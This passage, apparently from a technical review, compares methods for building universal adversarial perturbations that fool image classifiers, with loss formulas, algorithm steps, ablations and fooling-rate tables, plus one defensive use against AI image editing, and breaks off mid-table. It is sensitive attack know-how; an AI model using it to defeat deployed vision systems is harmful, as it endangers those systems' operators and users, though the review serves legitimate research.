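PSP-UAP (2025) gets its images from the perturbation itself. Lee and colleagues noticed that the network assigns different classes to different parts of an unfinished perturbation. In one example built on DenseNet-121 and enhanced for display, the network classified the whole pattern as "safe" but crops from it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Even when two crops received the same label, heat maps of the regions that influenced the decision differed. Ordinary photographs are similar, since their parts may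 show different things.

At each iteration, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a random background z, using the same curriculum as TRM-UAP, and add the current perturbation δ to it.
2. Cut ten random regions from the sum, and enlarge each to full size. These are the images x₁ to x₁₀, which Lee and colleagues call semantic samples.
3. Choose a transformation T at random: a rotation of up to 6 degrees, a rescaling by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of the four quarters of the image.
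4. Add δ to each image again, apply T, and measure how much δ changes the network's output. Give more weight to images on which it changes little.
5. Take a gradient step on δ that increases the weighted activations, and clip δ to the bound.

The network therefore receives an enlarged crop of the pattern as part of the background, with the whole pattern added on top. When the background is plain noise, the optimizer can keep strengthening the features that the pattern already excites. When it includes a crop, some of those features may already be present, and the pattern has to raise the activations further with them there. The images change as the pattern changes. Lee and colleagues found that the patterns were more varied early in the optimization than at the end, so the early crops probably offer the most variety.

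The weights in step 4 come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

wₙ = 1 / D_KL( P ‖ Q ), where P = f(T(xₙ)), Q = f(T(xₙ + δ)) and D_KL( P ‖ Q ) = Σ_c P_c log( P_c / Q_c )

Here f gives the network's probabilities, softened by a temperature. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. An image whose output barely changes, with a divergence of 0.1, gets a weight of 10, while one with a divergence of 2 gets 0.5. The weights are meant to stop crops that δ already affects strongly from dominating the optimization.

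The paper gives the loss as

L(δ) = −Σₙ Σᵢ log( wₙ ‖ℓᵢ( T(xₙ + δ) )‖₂ )

where i runs over the chosen convolutional layers. This formula does not do what Lee and colleagues describe. Each term equals log wₙ plus the log of the activation. If the program treats wₙ as a constant, log wₙ has no gradient and the weights have no effect. If the program differentiates through wₙ, the result is worse, because −log wₙ equals log D_KL, and minimizing it would make the perturbation change the output less. The weights work as intended only if they multiply the log from outside, as in wₙ log ‖ℓᵢ‖₂, and the published results presumably come from a version that does this.

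PSP-UAP reached white-box rates of 96.26% on VGG-16, 94.65% on VGG-19, 91.77% on AlexNet, 85.65% on ResNet-152 and 81.43% on GoogLeNet. The ResNet-152 result is the most notable, since Cosine-UAP had reached 65.4% with jigsaws and the best earlier data-free result that Lee and colleagues list was AT-UAP-U's 73.15%. Cosine-UAP and TRM-UAP both did better than PSP-UAP on GoogLeNet.

The method changed 86.57% of labels on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, compared with 40.71% for TRM-UAP. It changed only 9.54% on DeiT3, a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they and earlier researchers designed for convolutional networks, so better backgrounds alone may not help on vision transformers.

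### Which parts of PSP-UAP help

Lee and colleagues built perturbations on ResNet-152, adding one component at a time, and tested them on five networks including ResNet-152. With ten images per step, crops gave higher fooling rates than random backgrounds. Adding either the weights or the transformations to the crops raised the rates further, and adding both worked best. The crops helped less when AlexNet was the surrogate, and when VGG-19 or Inception-v3 was the surrogate, the weights alone lowered the rates on several targets. A single crop per step was enough to beat the other data-free methods on the ImageNet validation photographs.

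In another ablation, Lee and colleagues added the transformations to GD-UAP and TRM-UAP. The transformations lowered the average fooling rate with the usual random backgrounds but raised it when crops replaced them. They take this as evidence that transformations are useful only when the images have semantic content, meaning features that the network associates with classes.

A simpler explanation also fits. A rotated or shuffled noise image is just another noise image, so the transformation adds no variety to the background. It also rotates or shuffles δ, so the optimizer tunes δ for positions and sizes that never occur in the test. Transforming crops has the same drawback, but it does add variety, because an enlarged or rearranged crop contains shapes at new scales and in new places. The background needs visible structure to provide this variety, though the structure doesn't have to resemble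 any class.

Cosine-UAP's results with resizing support the simpler explanation. Its jigsaw images have no class content, yet resizing the pattern during optimization improved transfer. For a pattern built on VGG-16, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet rose from 48.97% to 56.96%. Lee and colleagues describe PSP-UAP as the first data-free method to use input transformations. Cosine-UAP's resizing is a similar idea, although Zhang and colleagues resized only the pattern.

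PSP-UAP's transformations sometimes lower the white-box rate as well. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because their loss includes shallow layers, whose activations change more than those of deep layers when an image is rotated or rescaled.

### Jigsaws for protecting pictures from AI editing

The 2026 paper *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, which shares two authors with PSP-UAP, uses jigsaws defensively. A person adds one precomputed pattern to a picture before publishing it, so that an AI editor can no longer alter the picture convincingly. The editors are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. A text prompt guides these steps through cross-attention layers, which relate each part of the image to the words.

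The method picks a target, such as a tiger, and generates one picture of it. It then optimizes the pattern so that any image carrying it produces the same cross-attention outputs as the tiger picture:

L(δ) = Σ_l ‖ CA_l(x + δ, t) − CA_l(x_target, t) ‖₂²

CA_l is the output of cross-attention layer l, and t is the target prompt. In the data-free version, x is a jigsaw image. The full version uses 10,000 captioned pictures and adds a second loss that pushes the outputs away from those for the original picture and its caption. The perturbation bound is the usual 10.

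To measure protection, the researchers edited 500 generated pictures with and without the pattern and compared the results using LPIPS, a standard score for perceptual difference. A higher score means the pattern disrupted the edit more. They built the patterns on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also tested them on another editor, InstructPix2Pix.

| Training images and loss | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | InstructPix2Pix |
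|---|---|---|
| Jigsaws, target loss | 0.557 | 0.464 |
| Real pictures, target loss | 0.585 | 0.514 |
| Real pictures, both losses | 0.606 | 0.527 |

The jigsaw pattern did better than three existing protection methods that the researchers had adapted to produce universal patterns from real data. The three methods scored between 0.452 and 0.548 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Replacing jigsaws with real pictures while keeping the same loss added 0.028 on the model used to build the pattern and 0.050 on InstructPix2Pix, so the real pictures helped more when the pattern had to work on a different editor.

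The pattern has to make a cow or a bus register as a tiger. Jigsaws may suit this task because the loss takes the tiger's features directly from the target picture, so the backgrounds only need to be varied enough that the pattern works on many images. The main tests on real photographs cover only the version trained on real pictures, so the evidence for the jigsaw version comes from generated images.

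### Pixel range, edges or class content

Most of these methods introduced a new background together with a new loss, which makes it hard to tell what the background contributed. Cosine-UAP's comparison is the most useful because it changes only the background. Replacing Gaussian noise with jigsaws of a fixed frequency added 30 points on GoogLeNet, 13 on ResNet-152, and five to ten on the two VGG networks, but made no real difference on AlexNet. Varying the frequency added another two to nine points. Edges and smooth regions of different sizes therefore provide much of what photographs do, at least with this loss.

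A realistic pixel range helps, but an attack can succeed without it. Most pixels in AT-UAP-U's images stay close to mid-grey, yet the method beat Cosine-UAP with jigsaws on every network except GoogLeNet. Flat images beat Gaussian noise on both VGG networks, even though each flat image has no range, but they gave the lowest rate in the comparison on ResNet-152.

The evidence that class content matters is less consistent. It comes mainly from ResNet-152, where jigsaws fall furthest short of photographs and where AT-UAP-U and PSP-UAP made their largest gains over Cosine-UAP. But AAA's class impressions also contain features of specific classes, and AAA reached only 60.72% on that network, less than Cosine-UAP with jigsaws. AAA's low result may be due to its generator rather than its images.

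It is also unclear whether PSP-UAP's crops supply useful class content. "Brain coral" is a repeated texture, and networks trained on ImageNet readily assign textures to classes, as the artificial "honeycomb" pattern in PD-UA showed. The crops differ from noise in their labels, but also in their coherent edges and repeated shapes at several scales. Lee and colleagues compared them only with random backgrounds, which lack both the labels and the structure. Crops from a hand-drawn texture, such as the circles and diamonds that Liu, Ji and colleagues used as starting points, would have similar structure without being tuned to the network. If these crops worked as well, the labels would be a side effect of the texture.

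## Photographs from other datasets

Photographs were the best backgrounds in the Cosine-UAP comparison, but they came from ImageNet, the target's own training set. An attacker without that set can still download millions of other photographs. Any large collection should be enough if the optimization depends only on the edges, textures and objects that all photographs share, but pictures of other things could make the perturbation less effective if the optimization also depends on where the target's classes border on one another.

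Two published tests disagree about whether photographs from another dataset work as well as ImageNet photographs for building a perturbation against GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues used photographs of scenes and got a fooling rate of 28.17%, compared with 78.5% for ImageNet photographs. In 2020, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* reported 76.4% with scenes and 77.7% with ImageNet photographs.

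### Swapping Places and ImageNet

The scenes in the 2018 test came from Places-205, a collection labelled by type of place. Mopuri and colleagues took copies of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet trained on each dataset and ran the 2016 label-flipping method on them with 10,000 photographs from the other dataset. The table gives the fooling rates in percent, along with the rates for photographs from the same dataset where they list them.

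| Network | Trained on | ImageNet photographs | Places-205 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 93.1 | 73.09 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 78.5 | 28.17 |
| CaffeNet | Places-205 | 77.21 | – |
| GoogLeNet | Places-205 | 52.53 | – |

They conclude that methods which push images over decision boundaries need images from the target's training distribution. The GoogLeNet result supports this, since the label-flipping method did about as well with 10,000 scenes as with 500 ImageNet photographs, which had given a little over 30%. On CaffeNet, though, the pattern built from scenes was still more than three-quarters as strong as the one built from ImageNet photographs. For the two networks trained on Places-205, the loss is unknown because there is no figure for a pattern built from Places-205 photographs.

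Mopuri and Garg had already argued in 2017 that the label-flipping method was tied to the target's data, because it needed many training photographs. This is weaker evidence than the swap, because the method might need many photographs but work with photographs from any source. The swap keeps the number of photographs at 10,000 and changes only their source.

### Which input determines the logits

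The 2020 method, which later papers call F-UAP, came out of an attempt to measure how much a photograph and a perturbation each contribute to the network's output. Let L_a be the list of 1,000 logits for one input, L_b the list for another, and L_c the list for their sum, c = a + b. The researchers compared the lists using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r(L_a, L_c) = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

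Here cov is the covariance, and σ_a and σ_c are the standard deviations of the two lists. The coefficient is 1 if one list is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If L_c correlates much more strongly with L_b than with L_a, then b contributes more to the output.

They first tried this on VGG-19 with 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair together. For 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph had the higher correlation. For the other 555 pairs, the sum got a label that matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together. When one input dominates, the coefficient is therefore a reasonable guide to which one it is.

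Next they added Gaussian noise to a photograph. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (pixels run from 0 to 1), the logits of the noisy photograph still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean one. The logits of the noise alone had little correlation with those of the noisy photograph.

When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the logits of the perturbed photograph followed those of the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those of the clean photograph. The researchers concluded that the perturbation supplies the features and the photograph acts as noise. The logits of perturbations computed for a single photograph correlated only weakly with those of the perturbed photograph, so these perturbations seem to work only in combination with that photograph. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They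 are Features*, a shorter account of the same work, Benz, Zhang and colleagues write more cautiously that universal perturbations "behave like features".

The main analysis used one photograph, one target class and one network, but later measurements agree with it. Zhang and colleagues compared activations layer by layer for 100 photographs and an untargeted perturbation. The perturbed photograph's activations resembled the clean photograph's more in the first few layers and the perturbation's more in most later layers. Ye, Qin and colleagues found the same trend on VGG-19 across 10,000 photographs in *Dominant Patterns* (2021).

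The researchers tried photographs from other datasets because, if photographs are only noise to the perturbation, their subject should not matter. Calling them noise overstates the case, though, since plain white images and Gaussian noise both did worse than photographs as backgrounds. The finished pattern overrides the photograph in the late layers, but it apparently has to be optimized against realistic images to do so.

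### A loss that raises one logit

F-UAP chooses a target class t and tries to make the network assign it to every image. Its loss compares the target's logit with the highest of the others:

L(δ) = max( max_{i≠t} s_i(x + δ) − s_t(x + δ), −κ )

Here s_i is the logit of class i and κ is a margin. If the target class has a logit of 9 and the highest logit among the other classes is 12, the loss is 3. Once the target's logit is higher than all the others by at least κ, the loss stays at −κ and that photograph no longer affects the pattern. The optimizer can then work on photographs that haven't reached this margin, instead of making confident errors more confident.

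In one version, the gradient raises the target's logit and lowers the rival's. In the other, the gradient acts only on the target's logit, and the rival's serves as a reference. The researchers preferred the second version because they wanted a pattern full of target-class features, and lowering a rival's logit could use part of the pattern for something else.

They write that the second version generally outperforms the other losses they tried, but this depends on the measure. Across five networks with "sea lion" as the target, the second version changed an average of 86.2% of labels, compared with 84.1% for the first. The share of images classified as "sea lion" averaged 66.7% for the second version and 68.5% for the first.

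The algorithm is short:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Draw 32 photographs at random from the proxy dataset.
3. Add δ to each, and average the gradient of the loss over the batch.
4. Update δ with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.005.
5. Rescale δ so that its largest value equals the bound of 10.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 1,000 iterations.

The photographs do not need labels, because the loss uses only the chosen class and the network's own logits.

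### Four datasets compared

The researchers built perturbations with photographs from ImageNet, COCO, Pascal VOC and Places365, a later scene collection. They averaged the results over eight target classes. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of labels changed, and the second is the percentage of images assigned to the target class.

| Photographs | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
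|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.9 / 48.6 | 77.7 / 59.9 | 92.5 / 75.0 | 91.6 / 71.6 | 80.8 / 66.3 |
| COCO | 89.9 / 47.2 | 76.8 / 59.8 | 92.2 / 75.1 | 91.6 / 68.8 | 79.9 / 65.7 |
| Pascal VOC | 88.9 / 46.9 | 76.7 / 58.9 | 92.2 / 74.7 | 90.5 / 68.8 | 79.1 / 65.2 |
| Places365 | 90.0 / 42.6 | 76.4 / 60.0 | 92.1 / 73.4 | 91.5 / 64.5 | 78.0 / 62.5 |

The source of the photographs hardly affected how often the perturbations changed labels. The largest drop from ImageNet was 2.8 points, with Places365 on ResNet-152. Scene photographs were somewhat worse for reaching the target class, by six points on AlexNet and seven on VGG-19. Results also varied a lot between target classes. The standard deviation over the eight classes was 17 points on VGG-19 with Places365, so the averages for any one dataset are rough.

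With the same targeted loss, ImageNet leads COCO by only 0.9 points on both GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. A separate comparison shows a much larger gap, with 88.94% for ImageNet against 76.8% for COCO on GoogLeNet, and 90.08% against 79.9% on ResNet-152. Nearly all of that gap arises because the ImageNet perturbation there is untargeted and can push images towards any class, while the COCO perturbation has a fixed target.

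F-UAP's untargeted loss needed each photograph's true label and was meant to make the network score any other class higher. Photographs from COCO or Places365 have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers stated that an untargeted perturbation required the original training data. That requirement came from the loss they used, and Cosine-UAP removed it a year later by comparing the network's logits with and without the perturbation.

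### Why the two tests disagree

What the photographs depict cannot explain the conflict. With photographs of scenes as the proxy data and an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet as the target, F-UAP lost 1.3 points and the label-flipping method lost 50. The number of photographs cannot explain it either, since the label-flipping method used 10,000 from each source.

But F-UAP differs from the label-flipping method in its loss, its use of gradient steps on batches and its fixed target class. Weng and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on these differences, because they kept the optimizer the same and changed the loss and the dataset. They used 20,000 photographs from either ImageNet or COCO, in batches of 20, for five passes. The table gives the average white-box fooling rate (%) of untargeted perturbations on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

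| Loss | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of logits | 96.11 | 95.56 |
| Lower the probability of the predicted class | 94.21 | 93.27 |
| The same, measured relative to the clean image | 94.20 | 93.96 |
| Maximize layer activations | 89.97 | 90.02 |
| Margin between the predicted class and the best rival | 88.25 | 77.50 |
| Raise the least likely class | 87.93 | 85.44 |

Using COCO instead of ImageNet reduced performance by at most 2.5 points for five of the six losses. With the untargeted margin loss, the drop was almost 11 points on average and over 14 on ResNet-50. This is F-UAP's untargeted loss with the network's predicted label replacing the true one, so it works on unlabelled photographs. Weng and colleagues conclude that the original training data is unnecessary, which fits most of their results, but they do not discuss this exception. With the same loss, perturbations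 from ResNet-50 also transferred less well when built on COCO, changing 44.26% of labels on four other networks, compared with 57.03% when built on ImageNet. With the cosine loss, that gap was only 2.5 points, and COCO did better than ImageNet for perturbations from VGG-19.

With a fixed target class, the margin loss worked about as well with COCO as with ImageNet: 78.37% of images were classified as the target with COCO and 78.09% with ImageNet. With COCO, fixing a target also raised the share of labels changed to 90.67%, from 77.50% when any new label counted. A fixed target is not required for proxy photographs to work, though, because the cosine loss did well with COCO without one.

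A likely reason is that some photographs are too easy to mislabel. A street scene may match no ImageNet class well, so its two highest logits are close together and a weak pattern can reverse them. The untargeted margin loss then stops using that photograph, even though a clear picture of a single dog would have needed a stronger pattern. The cosine loss continues to use a photograph after its label has changed. With a fixed target, even the street scene is hard, because the pattern must add enough features to make it look like a sea lion. Weng and colleagues do not report how close their COCO photographs were to a change of label, so this explanation is untested.

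Photographs that are easy to mislabel should be an even bigger problem for the label-flipping method, because it pushes each one only as far as the nearest class boundary. If the scenes are easy to mislabel, the method could stop with a pattern too weak for ImageNet photographs. Mopuri and colleagues do not report the fooling rate on the scenes, which would show whether this happened.

The choice of loss therefore explains some of the conflict, but probably not all of it, since an 11-point drop is much smaller than the 50 points on GoogLeNet. Correcting one photograph at a time may account for the rest. Running the untargeted margin loss in batches on GoogLeNet with scene photographs could separate the two effects.

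Weng and colleagues also used the margin loss to train a generator instead of a single pattern, and the fooling rate fell only from 97.91% to 96.72% with COCO. But their generators produce a different perturbation for each image, so this result doesn't show that a better optimizer would help a fixed pattern.

### Four classes, or a few dozen photographs

Ye and colleagues built untargeted perturbations without labels by making the logits of a perturbed photograph as similar as possible to those of the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues had tried the same idea as a variant of Cosine-UAP. Ye and colleagues ran their method on 40,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 118,287 COCO photographs, and 4,000 images generated by BigGAN, which covered only four ImageNet classes. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

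| Network | ImageNet | COCO | BigGAN, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.79 | 96.49 | 93.61 |
| GoogLeNet | 90.45 | 90.25 | 86.65 |
| VGG-16 | 97.40 | 97.44 | 95.44 |
| VGG-19 | 97.45 | 97.30 | 94.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.38 | 94.44 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-152 | 94.17 | 93.45 | 82.62 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.61 | 91.14 | 80.61 |

Perturbations trained on COCO matched those trained on ImageNet on every network except DenseNet-121, where they were 4.5 points behind. But the comparison favours COCO, because each run went through its dataset up to ten times, which allows about 37,000 steps on COCO and 12,500 on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues used equal numbers of photographs and still found almost no difference with a cosine loss.

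Ye and colleagues attribute the weaker BigGAN results to a lack of variety, but the small number of steps is just as likely a cause. Ten passes through 4,000 images amount to only 1,250 steps. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of loss with real ImageNet photographs for 1,000 steps and got 80.2% on ResNet-152, slightly below the BigGAN figure.

F-UAP's results support the same conclusion, because F-UAP takes 1,000 steps whatever the size of the dataset. When Ye and colleagues ran it on the BigGAN images, it changed 79.24% of labels on ResNet-152, compared with 79.90% for COCO. On the other four networks, results from the two sources differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Images from four classes were therefore enough for a targeted perturbation. The images still depended on the target's data, though, because BigGAN was trained on ImageNet.

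Zhang and colleagues used photographs from a single ImageNet class, and the fooling rate was only marginally lower than with all 1,000 classes. An untargeted perturbation usually makes the network give most images the same wrong label, and that label changed when they used photographs from a different class.

Ye and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed datasets. VGG-16 labelled most images "sock" when the perturbation was built on ImageNet, "church" when it was built on COCO and "brain coral" when it was built on BigGAN images. On VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the perturbations built on ImageNet and COCO produced the same dominant label. The photographs can influence which features the perturbation contains, even when they barely affect how many labels it changes.

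Few photographs are needed, at least when they come from ImageNet, since Cosine-UAP worked well with only 32. Earlier methods failed on small samples, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Random cropping, flipping and rotation reduce this overfitting.

A larger sample still helps when the perturbation has to work on other networks. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compared several methods using 500 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. AT-UAP, the photograph-based counterpart of AT-UAP-U, was optimized on more than one network at once, and its average over six networks rose from 62.03% with 500 photographs to 72.17% with 10,000. The two networks marked in the results, presumably the surrogates, gained two and five points, while the other four gained between 11 and 15. The paper's own method, DM-UAP, improves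 most on a plain gradient method when photographs are scarce, by about 8 to 45 points with 500 photographs and about 3 to 11 with 10,000.

These small-sample tests used ImageNet photographs, and the proxy tests used thousands of photographs. An attacker with only a few dozen unrelated photographs would face both handicaps, and neither set of tests measured their combined effect. The proxy comparisons also cover only convolutional networks, not vision transformers.

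### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

COCO and Places365 still resemble ImageNet, since all three contain ordinary photographs of many of the same objects. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on images much less similar to ImageNet, such as paintings, comics or chest X-rays. They then used the generators to perturb ImageNet photographs, with fooling rates of up to about 99% at a bound of 10.

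Their generator takes an image and returns a perturbed version, which the method clips to the bound. A trained classifier with fixed weights judges the result, and training adjusts only the generator. The images need no labels, because the classifier's own prediction for the clean image, y, can serve as the label. The loss compares the logits before and after the change:

maximize cross-entropy( s(x′) − s(x), y )

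Here x′ is the perturbed image. Suppose the clean logits are (8, 2, 0) and the generator has lowered the first to 6. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the new logits, (6, 2, 0), which still give the first class a probability of 98%, so its gradient on the first logit is about 0.02. The relative version uses the differences between the new and clean logits, (−2, 0, 0), which give the first class a probability of 6%, so the gradient is about 0.94. The relative version therefore provides a strong training signal even for an image that the classifier labels very confidently.

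With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and paintings as the training images, the relative loss raised the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 79.21% to 86.95% and on DenseNet-121 from 66.45% to 75.21%. Naseer and colleagues argue that measuring relative change makes the attack less dependent on the kind of image. The effect was much smaller in tests by Weng and colleagues, where a fixed pattern lost 0.24 points with COCO under the relative loss and 0.94 under the ordinary one. Paintings differ from ImageNet photographs more than COCO does, so the relative loss can help more with paintings.

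In these tests, the surrogate had still been trained on ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues also replaced that surrogate with ChexNet, a network for diagnosing chest X-rays. ChexNet does not classify ImageNet photographs, although its developers started from weights trained on ImageNet. The table gives the fooling rates, in percent, on ImageNet photographs at a bound of 10.

| Generator trained on | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
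|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, Gaussian noise | 23.59 | 18.06 | 17.05 |
| Chest X-rays | 40.81 | 22.00 | 20.53 |
| Paintings | 47.12 | 31.52 | 29.00 |
| Comics | 48.47 | 33.69 | 31.81 |

These rates are far lower, and on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 the X-ray generator barely beat random noise. Using a surrogate that classifies ImageNet photographs evidently mattered much more than training the generator on them. Even with an X-ray network as the surrogate, X-rays were the worst of the three sources. They are grey and look much alike, while paintings and comics have more varied colours and shapes.

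This is only indirect evidence about universal perturbations, because the generator takes each photograph as input and can adapt to it in ways that a fixed pattern cannot. That may explain some of its success with paintings. But a generator trained on X-rays also has to process colour photographs very unlike its training images, a difficulty that a fixed pattern doesn't have. Running Cosine-UAP or F-UAP on the same paintings and X-rays would show how well a fixed pattern does.

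## How strong the perturbations are, and how far they transfer

Between 2018 and 2025, the average white-box fooling rate of data-free perturbations on five standard ImageNet networks rose from about 65% to 90%. Methods that use the training photographs still do better, at about 96%. But when a perturbation is tested on a network it was not built on, the best data-free method outperforms those methods for most of the surrogates tested.

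### White-box fooling rates

The table lists white-box rates, in percent, at the usual bound of 10. The first eight methods optimize the pattern without photographs. F-UAP uses COCO photographs, and the last three methods use ImageNet training photographs.

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, range prior (2018) | 87.02 | 71.44 | 63.08 | 64.67 | 37.30 | 64.70 |
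| AAA (2018) | 89.04 | 75.28 | 71.59 | 72.84 | 60.72 | 73.89 |
| PD-UA, no background (2019) | – | 67.12 | 53.09 | 48.95 | 53.51 | – |
| Cosine-UAP, jigsaws (2021) | 91.07 | 87.57 | 89.48 | 86.81 | 65.35 | 84.06 |
| AT-UAP-U (2022) | 96.66 | 82.60 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 | 87.95 |
| TRM-UAP (2023) | 93.53 | 85.32 | 94.30 | 91.35 | 67.46 | 86.39 |
| IntriUAP (2025) | 94.03 | 60.42 | 93.40 | 92.28 | 65.47 | 81.12 |
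| PSP-UAP (2025) | 91.77 | 81.43 | 96.26 | 94.65 | 85.65 | 89.95 |
| F-UAP, COCO (2020) | 89.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| Label-flipping method (2016) | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| SGA-UAP (2023) | 97.43 | 92.12 | 98.36 | 97.69 | 94.04 | 95.93 |
| DM-UAP (2025) | 97.19 | 93.28 | 98.43 | 97.81 | 92.90 | 95.92 |

For GD-UAP, AAA and the 2016 method, the AlexNet column shows results on CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. Mopuri and colleagues report a higher mean for GD-UAP (69.24%) because they also include VGG-F, on which it reached 91.91%.

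IntriUAP came out four years after Cosine-UAP but has a lower average, mostly because of its result on GoogLeNet. Among the data-free methods, AT-UAP-U does best on AlexNet, Cosine-UAP on GoogLeNet, and PSP-UAP on the other three networks.

The largest change was on ResNet-152, where GD-UAP was 47 points behind the 2016 method in 2018 and PSP-UAP is slightly ahead of it. SGA-UAP, which combines gradients from many small batches of photographs, still beats PSP-UAP by more than eight points on that network, but by only two or three points on the two VGG networks.

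*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* introduces DM-UAP, which slightly varies the surrogate's weights while optimizing the pattern, so that the pattern cannot rely on one exact set of weights. The researchers report that DM-UAP beats SGA-UAP by about one point, but they compare it with their own rerun of SGA-UAP, which averaged 94.98%. DM-UAP only ties the higher SGA-UAP figures in the table, which Lee and colleagues and Yan and Tian both list.

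### Transfer to other networks

In 2018, GD-UAP's patterns changed an average of 45.13% of labels across the 30 pairs of different networks. Later papers usually drop VGG-F, which leaves 20 pairs. They also tend to report an average over all five networks, including the surrogate, so each average combines one white-box result with four transfer results.

Each entry in the next table is the average fooling rate, in percent, on the four networks other than the surrogate. SGA-UAP and DM-UAP use 10,000 training photographs, and the other methods use none. For GD-UAP, CaffeNet again replaces AlexNet, both in the AlexNet row and as a target.

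| Surrogate | GD-UAP (2018) | AT-UAP-U (2022) | TRM-UAP (2023) | IntriUAP (2025) | PSP-UAP (2025) | SGA-UAP (2023) | DM-UAP (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.1 | 61.3 | 44.3 | 58.7 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| VGG-16 | 47.4 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 49.5 | 70.5 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| VGG-19 | 45.4 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 51.8 | 67.4 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 38.8 | 59.6 | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
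| ResNet-152 | 31.5 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 46.4 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
| Average | 42.0 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that PSP-UAP "even surpasses data-dependent UAP methods". On transfer, that is true for four of the five surrogates. The exception is GoogLeNet, where SGA-UAP is ahead by 1.7 points. PSP-UAP has the higher rate in 14 of the 20 individual pairs.

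PSP-UAP's lead over SGA-UAP grows when the average leaves out the surrogate, ResNet-152. The lead is 5.2 points with ResNet-152 included (79.28% to 74.09%) and 8.6 points without it, because SGA-UAP does better in the white-box test on ResNet-152.

DM-UAP transfers slightly better than SGA-UAP on average, but PSP-UAP beats it from every surrogate, by one point from GoogLeNet and by about ten from AlexNet. The GoogLeNet exception, where PSP-UAP trails SGA-UAP, depends on which run of SGA-UAP is used. In the figures that Lee and colleagues use, SGA-UAP's patterns from GoogLeNet averaged 71.8% on the other four networks, which puts PSP-UAP behind. When the DM-UAP researchers reran SGA-UAP, the average was 66.5%, which puts PSP-UAP ahead.

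PSP-UAP's lead over SGA-UAP comes mostly from two targets. Averaged over the other surrogates, it is 13 points higher when attacking ResNet-152 and 10 points higher when attacking GoogLeNet, but two to four points higher on the other three. These differences could partly come from testing the two methods on different trained copies of the networks. Lee and colleagues give standard deviations over five runs for PSP-UAP and TRM-UAP but none for SGA-UAP, so they probably took SGA-UAP's figures from its own paper. If so, a small difference between copies of ResNet-152 would affect a whole column of the comparison. Running both methods on the same copies would settle this.

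Photographs help less when the attacker has few of them. With 500 training photographs instead of 10,000, the average transfer rate drops from 64.3% to 59.4% for DM-UAP and, in the same researchers' runs, from 61.2% to 47.8% for SGA-UAP. An attacker with only a small leaked part of the training set might get better transfer by ignoring it and using PSP-UAP.

Using a second surrogate model does not clearly give patterns built from photographs an advantage over those built without them. DM-UAP patterns, built from photographs on AlexNet and VGG-16 jointly, changed 66.34% of GoogLeNet's labels and 51.48% of ResNet-152's. PSP-UAP patterns, built without photographs on VGG-16 alone, changed 64.89% and 74.10%, respectively.

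IntriUAP transfers much less well than you would expect from its white-box fooling rates. Its average transfer rate is only seven points above that of GD-UAP, a method from 2018. Yan and Tian correctly point out that IntriUAP beats SGA-UAP when AlexNet is the surrogate, but AT-UAP-U and PSP-UAP do even better in that setting. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, IntriUAP is barely better than GD-UAP.

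All of these averages include VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design. PSP-UAP patterns transfer between the two at rates of 92.6% and 94.6%. Excluding transfers between these two models lowers PSP-UAP's average from 70.4% to 67.9% and SGA-UAP's from 63.9% to 60.5%, so the ranking stays the same.

### A wider set of networks, and a different bound

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with TRM-UAP on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3-Large and Inception-v3. PSP-UAP still led, averaging 56.1% across the 12 pairs of different networks, compared with 45.0% for TRM-UAP. But its rate was 14 points lower than on the usual five networks, so results on those five may make transfer look easier than it is. Lee and colleagues did not test SGA-UAP or any other photograph-based method on the four networks, so the evidence for the claim about data-dependent methods comes only from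 the usual five.

They also tried other bounds. The table gives the average transfer rate, in percent, over the same 12 pairs.

| Bound (0–255 scale) | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|
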